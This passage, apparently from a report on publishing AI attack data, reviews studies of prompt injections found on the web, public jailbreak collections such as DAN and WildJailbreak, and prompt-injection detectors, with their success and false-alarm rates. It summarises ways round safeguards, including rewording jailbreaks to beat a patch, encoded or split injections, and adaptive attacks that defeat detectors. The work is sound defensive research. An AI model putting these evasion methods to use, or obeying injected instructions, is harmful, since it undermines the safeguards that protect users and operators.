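In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written about 80% of the injections on their own sites, so many of the writers were not attackers in the usual sense. In the full collection, roughly 4,000 injections were meant to stop AI systems from using the site's content, and another 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation, which is closer to the paid articles that Chinese companies use to influence AI answers.

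Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models given plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the models could see the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Removing a page's formatting before giving it to a model may therefore make injections more effective, because the model loses clues about which text was hidden or out of place.

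Google reported similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google thought the file-deletion example it examined was unlikely to succeed.

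Google's report also gives the most direct evidence on whether attackers reuse published work. Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that attackers had not yet used this research on a large scale.

The familiar wording of the injections found in the academic study doesn't show that attackers used competition datasets. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases taken from earlier research and public demonstrations, or created by varying those phrases, so any injection they found was bound to resemble something already published. Telling a model to ignore its instructions was also a well-known trick before HackAPrompt began, so attackers could have learned it elsewhere. A better sign of copying would be one of the odder inventions from the contests, such as HackAPrompt's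 padding trick. Neither study reports finding one, but neither compared its injections with the competition datasets.

Both searches would also have missed injections with unusual wording, and many of their matches were harmless. More than half of the academic study's matches in Common Crawl were not injections, and Google found that most of its initial matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. A filter that blocked the phrases used in these searches would also block much of the advice on how to defend an assistant.

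Attackers may have ignored the published work because simpler methods were enough or because there was little to gain. Google notes that AI systems used to be unreliable at carrying out harmful actions even after an injection succeeded. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The malicious injections it detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although from a low level. Spammers were also slow to adopt good words, so a few years of little use don't show that publishing attacks is safe.

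The public web is also a poor place to look for the kind of attack that LLMail-Inject simulated. Someone who had studied that dataset would email a particular person or company, and Common Crawl does not archive private mail. The companies that run email assistants are much better placed to look for copies of the published attacks.

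## Jailbreak prompts collected from the internet

Users began posting jailbreaks without any organized contest soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they traded improved versions on forums and chat servers. Researchers who republish these prompts do limited harm because anyone could already find them. The benefit of republishing them depends on whether defenses trained on the old prompts also stop later ones.

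### The "Do Anything Now" collection

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an early collection and is named after a prompt that told ChatGPT to play DAN, a character who could "do anything now" and ignore OpenAI's rules. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, the chat service Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying largely on tags that users had added.

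The tags were a rough guide. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) re-examined the collection's jailbreaks to train a detector and kept about a third. They wanted prompts that would work with any harmful request, but many of those they dropped were long role-plays written to get one explicit story.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only one. But 28 accounts kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. One Discord user published 36 jailbreaks over about 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4.

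Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similarly worded prompts. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and people shared these for 42 days on average. The larger families lasted 208 days, perhaps because people pass on and modify prompts that work. However, these figures measure how long people kept posting the prompts, which can stop working long before people stop sharing them.

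### OpenAI's patch

To find out how long the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues tried them on three versions of GPT-3.5, then the main model behind ChatGPT. They used 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from the rest, with questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's policy restricted. The model answered this share of the questions:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Other families, average | Other families, best prompt |
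|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

(The figures without a jailbreak are high because some categories, such as legal and financial advice, include questions that the model would often answer anyway.)

By November, adding a popular jailbreak to a question made the model much less likely to answer it. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the jailbreaks that had stopped working, evidently because of the jailbreak and not the question. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognized jailbreaks.

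The patch stopped most people who pasted an old jailbreak, but it gave much weaker protection against anyone willing to edit one. When the researchers made small random changes to about 10% of the words, the highest success rate of any prompt from the large families rose from 48% to 86%. The average success rate reached at most 39%. An attacker usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt.

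The patch also came late. The DAN family first appeared in January 2023, and jailbreaks still worked on the June version, which resisted many of HackAPrompt's prompts. Shen and colleagues saw no new posts from the DAN family after October and suggest that patches had discouraged people. But the version they found to be patched came out in November, so either OpenAI had changed the ChatGPT website earlier or people had stopped posting for other reasons.

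The public collection may not have contributed to this. Shen and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2023 and reported their findings to OpenAI. The company could have used their data, but it could just as easily have found the prompts on the forums or in its own traffic.

Developers have since replaced all the models in these results. The results show that a developer can block a well-known set of prompts, which is consistent with JailbreakBench, where Jailbreak Chat's most popular prompt failed against GPT-4. They don't show how well a modern model would resist a prompt rewritten to target it.

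### Hackers who tried public jailbreaks

By 2023, criminals were using jailbreaks in underground services built on public language models, according to research cited by Shen and colleagues. They also saw people on prompt-sharing websites offering a jailbreak packaged with a model as a service. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A collection made from public posts will therefore tend to miss the most closely guarded prompts.

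In January 2025, Google's threat-intelligence team reported seeing a handful of hackers paste publicly available jailbreaks into its Gemini models with small additions, such as a request for malware. It said the attempts had failed. In November 2025, it described hackers using cover stories instead, such as claiming to be students or players in a hacking competition.

This suggests that some attackers read public jailbreaks, and that a well-defended model can stop those who only copy them. But Google can describe only the attempts it noticed on its own products, and a successful jailbreak is probably harder to notice than a failed one. The hackers could also have copied their prompts from a forum without seeing a research dataset.

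### WildJailbreak

Chat logs contain many more jailbreak tactics than the forums do. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two public archives of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been told to attack anything. They found about 5,700 distinct tactics in about 16,850 harmful prompts. The same method found only 510 in 666 prompts from the "Do Anything Now" collection.

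The researchers first used the tactics for attack, having a language model combine them into new jailbreaks. Against GPT-4, this produced at least one working jailbreak for 80% of harmful requests, barely more than the 79% of an earlier automated method. The larger gain was in the variety of jailbreaks. When the researchers looked for up to five clearly different jailbreaks per request, allowing 30 tries, the average success rate was 60%, compared with 45% for the earlier method. In the comparison most favorable to the new method, it found 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as a rival.

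An attacker who needs only one working prompt would gain little from a varied collection. Variety is more useful to a developer searching for weaknesses, or to an attacker whose favorite prompt has stopped working.

The researchers then used the same tactics for defense. They built WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts, each paired with a suitable response. About half the prompts are harmful, and the others are harmless requests that resemble them. They trained a small open model, Llama 2, on 200,000 of these examples together with 300,000 ordinary ones. For comparison they trained the same model on other mixtures:

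| Safety examples in the training data | New WildJailbreak attacks that worked | "Do Anything Now" prompts that worked | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The few in the ordinary data | 60.4% | 49.7% | 1.6% |
| Older public safety datasets | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Training on WildJailbreak made the model much safer without making it refuse more of the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The model trained on only the harmful prompts refused more than half of these lookalikes, apparently because it had learned to reject anything that looked like a jailbreak. Defenders therefore need realistic harmless examples as much as they need attacks.

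The trained model resisted attacks from the program that wrote its training data much better than attacks from elsewhere. Even the 14% figure may make the model look more resistant than it is, because people in the chat logs had probably pasted in some of the same famous prompts. The "Do Anything Now" prompts also came from the same period as the logs. Jiang and colleagues did not test the model against people trying to defeat it, so these results don't show how long the protection would last.

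### Learning from a single example

No known defense stops every jailbreak, so a developer might do better to focus on reacting quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from the first successful attack of each kind.

The researchers chose six jailbreak strategies and made a variant of each. For example, one strategy hid the request in a simple code, and its variant used a different code. The target was a language model protected by a guard, a second model that checks each prompt and can block it. They repeated the test with three target models, including GPT-4o.

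The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then made about 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues retrained the guard on the results and on harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it would refuse no more of the training prompts than before.

This reduced the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for the variants. If half the attacks in each group had worked before, about 2 in 1,000 of the new attacks and 32 in 1,000 of the variants would work afterwards. The improvement depended on the imitations, since the average success rate across both groups was 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations.

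The researchers compared four other defenses. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to match the known jailbreaks, much as volunteers wrote rules for SpamAssassin. The patterns also worked well on attacks using the same strategies, but lost far more of their effectiveness on the variants. Retraining the guard worked best in both tests.

False positives are harder to judge. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, but the researchers measured them on WildChat, the archive of real conversations that also supplied the harmless training prompts. They acknowledge that the guard may have adapted to that archive. It might refuse more ordinary requests in a product whose users write differently.

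Peng and colleagues wrote the variants themselves and did not adapt them to the retrained guard. They warn that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to exploit it. The method also requires a developer to notice the first successful jailbreak, so it is better suited to misuse that takes many conversations than to cases where one answer could cause great harm.

A public collection could supply the first example of an attack, but a developer that monitors its own service would usually see an attack on its own model sooner. For this purpose, a defender needs an archive that covers a range of strategies, since one example of each may be enough.

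### Retraining on ten months of jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues' defense adapted once. To test whether a detector could keep up as jailbreaks changed, Piet and colleagues arranged 3,900 jailbreaks by date, from February to December 2023, alongside 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat.

About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the "Do Anything Now" collection, and the other 3,000 came from Jailbreak Chat, where users voted for the prompts that worked best. The site is no longer maintained, but the Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of its data. The researchers used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day, giving extra weight to those gaining votes quickly. They then combined each jailbreak with a different harmful request.

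They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Other versions of the detector learned from new prompts every week:

| Detector | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.7% |

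In the last row, nobody labelled any prompts after the first month. Each week the researchers used the detector's own classifications as labels for the new prompts, then retrained it on all the data so far. This works if jailbreaks change gradually. The detector still flags a new prompt that shares enough wording with an old one, and retraining on that prompt teaches it the unfamiliar parts, which helps it recognize the next version.

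The method needs enough labelled data at the start. When the detector began with one week of labelled data instead of a month, it could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a detector with human labels. With monthly retraining, the method's detection rate fell to 95.6%, almost the same as with no retraining.

The dataset also makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. The 3,000 jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat are only 76 prompts repeated with new requests attached, so after a prompt's first appearance, the detector mostly had to recognize it again. This may be realistic, because many people reuse popular jailbreaks, but the 99.7% figure depends heavily on repeats.

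Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. This assumption matters especially when a detector is trained on its own labels. If an attacker found a jailbreak that the detector classified as harmless, the next round of training would reinforce that error. Correct labels did not protect SpamBayes from poisoning, and here no person would be checking the labels.

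### Variants and new kinds of attack

The researchers then tried the detector on two kinds of jailbreak that were missing from its training data. People had written the prompts in the dataset, while programs generated the new ones by searching for text that would make a model comply. Of the new prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

The experiments used different measures, but the pattern is the same in both:

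| Study | Same kind of attack | Variants | New kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, reduction in successful attacks | 99.6% | 93.6% | not tested |
| Piet and colleagues, share of attacks detected | 99.7% | not tested separately | 10% and 14% |

The guard had seen an example of every strategy behind the variants that Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution", so its performance on them doesn't show that it could handle entirely new kinds of attack. So lessons from old jailbreaks seem to carry over well to close variants and poorly to unfamiliar methods.

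The low figures could be read as an argument for larger archives, although no archive can include methods that haven't been invented yet. Both of the new methods were public by the end of 2023, and JailbreakBench includes prompts made with one of them. A defender who had trained on examples of both would presumably have caught many more of the attacks. Hong and colleagues complain that most public resources contain too many early single-message, DAN-style prompts and too few other attacks. They labelled the prompts in JailbreakDB by source and tactic, which makes it easier to check what a collection lacks.

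Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that checks what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. If the model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It counts the jailbreak as an attack if the jailbreak gets the model to produce at least five different kinds of harm. The detector needs no training on attacks, and it caught 51% of the harmful prompts of one new kind and 79% of the other.

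On the main dataset, it caught 96% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The retrained detector caught 99.7% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also acts only after the model has answered, so it is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking them. Analysts could add the attacks it finds to the other detector's training data, which would give that detector the first example it lacks.

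### Reasons for release

JailbreakBench argues that publishing its prompts would do little harm and would help defenders. It also argues that publication would let other researchers repeat experiments, which they could not do because many papers had withheld their prompts and prompt-sharing sites were going offline. Chao and colleagues showed the prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing them.

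They list ten papers that used some part of the benchmark within two months, including Google's report on Gemini 1.5. Only two used the jailbreak prompts. Most used the list of harmful requests, and one used the instructions for the automated judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Peng and colleagues later also used the judge. Researchers therefore mostly used parts of the benchmark that would help an attacker less than the jailbreak prompts would.

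The argument that attackers already have the material is strongest for collections of existing posts, such as "Do Anything Now", and weaker for WildJailbreak, whose attacks were new. Jiang and colleagues argued that the added risk was small compared with the benefit to safety research, but they planned to require users to accept terms and explain why they needed the data.

### Gated access and renewable test sets

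Several other publishers have set conditions on access:

- **JailbreakQR.** Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakQR*, offer 400 jailbreak prompts with the model's responses and labels for how far each attack succeeded. Applicants must give an institutional email address or an ORCID, an identification number for researchers, and sign an agreement not to pass the data on without permission.
- **GuidedBench.** The publishers of *GuidedBench*, a test set of harmful questions, ask applicants how they plan to use it.
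- **A model trained on WildJailbreak.** AI2's *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak* asks for contact details and acceptance of its guidelines, and then grants access automatically.

These gates keep out casual visitors and give the publisher a record of who has the data, but they would not stop a determined attacker. Anyone can register for an ORCID, automatic gates grant access without checking the user's reasons, and an approved user can leak a file. Prompts are also hard to withdraw once they have been public, as the Internet Archive's copies of Jailbreak Chat show.

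Restricting access to old forum posts would mostly inconvenience researchers. Restrictions make more sense for data that doesn't exist elsewhere, such as newly generated attacks or expert verdicts on which attempts succeeded.

A fixed test set, gated or not, loses value as developers train on it and attackers move on to new methods. Jiang and colleagues note that many safety benchmarks have already become too easy or are contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the test questions in training. They call for tests that change as models improve. Shen and colleagues promised to update their collection twice a year, and JailbreakBench accepts new attacks from anyone. But an open repository publishes each attack as it arrives, so developers can soon train on it too. Testing whether a defense lasts requires attacks that the defender has not seen, so someone has to keep them private at least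 until the test is over.

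## Prompt-injection detectors trained on public data

Developers often train prompt-injection detectors on public attack collections and test them on other public ones. Meta trained its first Prompt Guard detector on a mix of open-source datasets of attacks and harmless text, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*. A high score may mean that a detector recognizes injections in general, or only that the test resembles its training data. Researchers tried to determine which in several 2026 studies.

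Many of these detectors screen what an AI agent's tools return, such as emails, calendar entries and web pages, in case an attacker has planted instructions there. The detector scores each output before it reaches the agent and blocks any that scores above a threshold. Detectors are popular because developers can add one without changing the agent or its model.

### Harmless and injected tool outputs

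Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on three public benchmarks. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and includes attacks to insert into the data the agent reads. Tau-bench simulates customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. It includes no attacks, so Liu took 62 from the InjecAgent benchmark and added them to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write.

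The test needed tool outputs known to be harmless and others known to contain an injection. AgentDojo and tau-bench both list the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls without any attack or language model and recorded what the tools returned. This gave 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from tau-bench.

Liu then inserted the attacks and ran the same calls again, labeling an output as an injection if it differed from its clean version and as harmless if it didn't. An earlier attempt to label outputs by searching for the attack's exact text had failed because AgentDojo reformats long passages, so the search missed every copy of one common attack.

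False alarms matter because blocking one harmless tool output can stop the user's whole task. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation, and PIGuard, a free detector from university researchers, gave this confirmation an attack score of 1.00, the maximum. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

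Liu therefore reports each detector's detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that rate produces many false alarms for a busy agent. If one output in 1,000 contains an injection, a detector that catches every injection and flags 1% of harmless outputs raises about ten false alarms for each real attack.

The threshold greatly affects the results. In the AgentDojo test with attacks inserted, PIGuard's default threshold caught 73.1% of injections but flagged 20.0% of harmless outputs. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 2.1% of injections.

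### Different winners on different benchmarks

These are the results for six of the fifteen detectors. The first three columns give detection rates at 1% false positives, and the last gives the false-positive rate at the default threshold:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | Tau-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
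| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. The rankings by false-positive rate agreed much better, at 0.67, so a benchmark is a better guide to a detector's false alarms on tool outputs than to the attacks it will catch.

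Mozilla AI's 2025 comparison of open detectors, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, used BIPIA's emails and tables. PIGuard took first place, according to WashU's *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, so someone who relied on BIPIA alone would have chosen it. The result was correct for those emails and tables but was a poor guide to how PIGuard would handle an agent's tool outputs.

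Formatting also affects detectors' results. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false positives at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. This did not solve the main problem, because PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks when the threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate.

### Contamination and familiar surroundings

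PIGuard's developers publish its training data, so Liu could check it for contamination, meaning overlap with the test data. It contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's training data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half.

Using the training half that way is normal practice, and the 95.1% in the table comes only from the test half. The figure for both halves together was 97.9%, so memorized attacks explain very little of PIGuard's success. But both halves came from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts their attacks into the same kinds of emails and tables. About 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails were also in PIGuard's training data. A benchmark can therefore be easy for a detector even if it contains none of the attacks the detector was trained on.

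InjecAgent's attacks offered a rare chance to test whether a detector recognizes familiar attacks in a new setting. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks, but as short standalone prompts. Liu's tau-bench test placed all 62 inside product records, a setting new to PIGuard. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it had not. Only nine attacks were new to it, and they may have been easier to detect, so the small difference means little. But the results show no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it.

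PIGuard had a long list of attack texts for InjecAgent, but the list gave it no measurable benefit once the attacks appeared somewhere new. This counts against publishing such lists, which is the usual way of sharing attack data.

Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, is evidence for the value of public data. Its developers trained it on public datasets, five of which contain injections planted in documents or tool responses. Liu searched those five and found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. The detector apparently learned something from public examples that carried over to other people's attacks, and it raised almost no false alarms.

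Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs. The comparison between Horizon-Labs and PIGuard can't prove this by itself, because Horizon-Labs is also newer, larger and able to read longer inputs. The searches would also have missed paraphrases, since they matched only exact copies. But if Liu is right, publishers should release each attack inside the email or record that carried it, along with similar harmless records. The harmless text could also help attackers. Lowd and Meek's spammers, for example, needed samples of ordinary English to find good words.

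No detector worked on every test. Some BIPIA injections ask for a harmless, unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, and the next best detector caught 39%. Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request and asked whether each tool output was meant to make the assistant do something else. The models caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks. One of them had finished training before AgentDojo came out, so it can't have memorized that benchmark.

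### Leaving out a whole dataset

A more systematic test for this problem is to train a detector on every available dataset but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The datasets included attacks from WildJailbreak and LLMail-Inject, along with harmless text such as the Enron emails that spam researchers had used. Fomin's detectors added up weighted signals from inside a language model as it processed each prompt, rather than reading the text directly.

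The detector built on a Llama model had an AUC of 0.996 when every dataset supplied both training and test prompts, and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, where the test prompts came from a dataset excluded from training. It rated a random harmless prompt as more likely to be an attack than a random attack prompt in about one in 250 pairs in the first test and one in 11 in the second. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

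For the six datasets that had prompts reserved for testing, Fomin compared the detector's accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in training. Accuracy differed by 1 to 25 percentage points. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of Enron emails when it had trained on others from the same archive, and 17.4% when it had not.

Some of what the detectors learned carried over to new datasets. Without any training on LLMail-Inject, the Llama detector caught 71.4% of that contest's attacks, at a threshold that flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts overall. It also caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, but the same kind of detector built on a small Qwen model caught none of them. A good result on one new dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

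This may happen because detectors learn to recognize datasets. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a detector that recognized a prompt's source could usually predict its label. Fomin trained another classifier that identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Spam filters trained on Enron mail may also have learned to recognize where messages came from.

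To find these shortcuts, Fomin checked how much each signal's weight depended on any one dataset:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here *w* is the weight of signal *j* in a detector trained on all the datasets, and the numerator is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. If leaving out one dataset reduces a weight from 2.0 to 0.2, *r* is at most 0.1, and the signal was useful mainly because of that dataset. Fomin counted signals with *r* of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 most important signals for the Llama model and 44% for a Gemma model, though other cutoffs gave from 14% to 56%.

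Deleting the Llama detector's 14 shortcuts barely changed its AUC because other signals made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the whole drop. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, with effects ranging from 1.75 points worse to 0.7 points better.

### One threshold on several kinds of text

Liu set each threshold using the same harmless outputs that appeared in the test, which no developer can do in advance. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors, one from the company ProtectAI and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas first set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a public collection of direct injections, then applied the same thresholds to other text.

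On BIPIA's emails and tables, the false-positive rate rose to 39.7% for ProtectAI's detector, 14.5% for the larger Prompt Guard and 2.7% for the smaller one. The three detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks, but 69%, 69% and 97% of planted instructions that changed how a model presented its answer, such as by translating it.

Biswas was mainly interested in calibration, or whether a score matches the real chance of an attack. About one in ten of the inputs that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.1 should be attacks. He calculated the detectors' average confidence that the attacks they missed were harmless, and it was always between 0.99 and 1.00.

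That figure sounds worse than it is. The thresholds lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack a detector missed had to score below 0.028, and the measure could hardly have come out lower than 0.97. The miss rates are more telling, because even with such low thresholds, the detectors missed 53% to 84% of the attacks in the collection used to set them.

He also shows how an overall calibration score can hide the problem. On scams and misinformation planted in documents, the larger Prompt Guard had a low overall calibration error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 test inputs were attacks, so that error adds only about 0.065 to the overall figure. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic, so they would affect the overall figure even less.

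The attacks that the detectors missed were often real threats. Biswas gave the planted instructions to two small language models with no other protection, and about two in five worked. The missed instructions were about as likely to work as the ones the detectors caught.

His results also support Liu's point about surrounding text. ProtectAI's detector gave innocently worded hijacking instructions an average score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside an ordinary document. It rated them as safer inside the document, even though indirect injection works by planting instructions in documents.

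### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

A detector can also fail by treating any discussion of security as an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors on about 27,000 prompts and tested them on several kinds of new input. On prompts like those in its training data, their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988, which means it caught most attacks and most of the inputs it flagged were attacks. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that test.

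They then tried two sets of harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. One set contained 872 prompts chosen by topic from public chat and instruction collections. The other contained 600 prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks. A common remedy for false alarms is to add harmless lookalikes to the training data, so they retrained the detectors with 419 of these. The table shows how many harmless prompts each detector flagged:

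| Detector and test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, researchers' prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, researchers' prompts | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, prompts from public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Adding harmless prompts that look like attacks to the training data worked almost perfectly on prompts that resembled the added examples, but hardly at all on prompts from other sources. Adding more of the same examples made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the public collections, so better-matched training data might still help. WildJailbreak's harmless examples had also kept a model from refusing lookalikes, but the PIDS-Bench results are a good reason to check whether such gains hold on prompts from other sources.

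Changing the threshold did not help either. No setting allowed any of their detectors to keep an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the prompts from public collections. Many of those prompts scored far above any sensible threshold.

Shire and Kim could see the reason in their simplest detector, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of words, much like a spam filter. It had learned to treat "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" as signs of an attack. It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions to make a legal research tool resist hijacking. The researchers chose these prompts because they were about sensitive topics, so a detector would flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic. But a company that sells security software might receive many such questions.

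### Learning a new type of attack from 24 examples

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built a dataset that removes two easy clues, position and vocabulary. Most of its 5,441 prompts give a task, such as summarizing, followed by a quoted document. An extra instruction appears either inside the document or after it, and can be harmless or malicious in either place. Harmless prompts also contain words like "ignore" and "override". A rule that guessed from position alone was right only 54.4% of the time on these prompts.

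Removing those clues did not make an ordinary test reliable. When Akhi chose the test prompts at random, the detector classified every one correctly, partly because 70% of them began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi then excluded three types of attack from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. On a test that included these types, the detector's accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for labelling every prompt as an attack.

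The detector's weakness was easy to repair. Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data, and accuracy on the remaining test prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Using a larger model or more of the original training data had no such effect. The large gain from so few examples agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that a defender can learn a lot from the first example of a new jailbreak strategy.

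Akhi also measured the repair's side effects, using encoded prompts of kinds absent from the dataset. The detector caught 96.0% of the malicious ones, up from 23.3%, but passed only 9.3% of the harmless ones, down from 92.0%. All the encoded examples in its training data were attacks, so it had apparently learned to treat encoded text as malicious. Anyone who adds new attacks to a detector's training data should therefore add harmless prompts in the same form.

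The dataset is artificial, and the detector trained on it did not transfer well to attacks written by people. It caught only 22.2% of injections in a public collection from the company deepset. A detector that deepset had trained on another part of that collection caught 98.3% and made no false alarms there, but it flagged 332 of Akhi's 418 harmless prompts.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

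Nearly all these tests used static attacks, and an attacker who targets a particular detector should do better. In one exception, Biswas had a program reword injections to get past the detectors, which then missed almost all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses against attacks adapted to each one. The attackers included automated systems with plenty of computing power and more than 500 people in an online competition. In their original evaluations, most of the defenses had let almost no attacks succeed. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

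Four of the twelve were stand-alone classifiers, like most of the detectors Liu tested. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags so much text, including harmless text. Human competitors also got hundreds of attacks past the detectors.

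The gap between static and adaptive attacks was largest for defenses that change the instructions given to the model. The static attacks supplied with AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two such defenses, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For one defense that trains the model itself, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

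Preparing for adaptive attacks did not guarantee success either. DataSentinel, which detects injections by a different method, was trained against simulated attackers, and its developers reported that it missed almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case they tried. Li and colleagues' method for retraining spam filters also depends on how good the simulated attacker is.

The attacking programs could see each detector's score and verdict. Anyone who downloads an open detector can see these too, but the operator of a hosted detector can hide the scores. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take, so their success rates don't predict how often ordinary attackers would succeed. They still recommend detectors because they take few resources to run and can stop unsophisticated attacks.

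### Replies and new defenses in 2026

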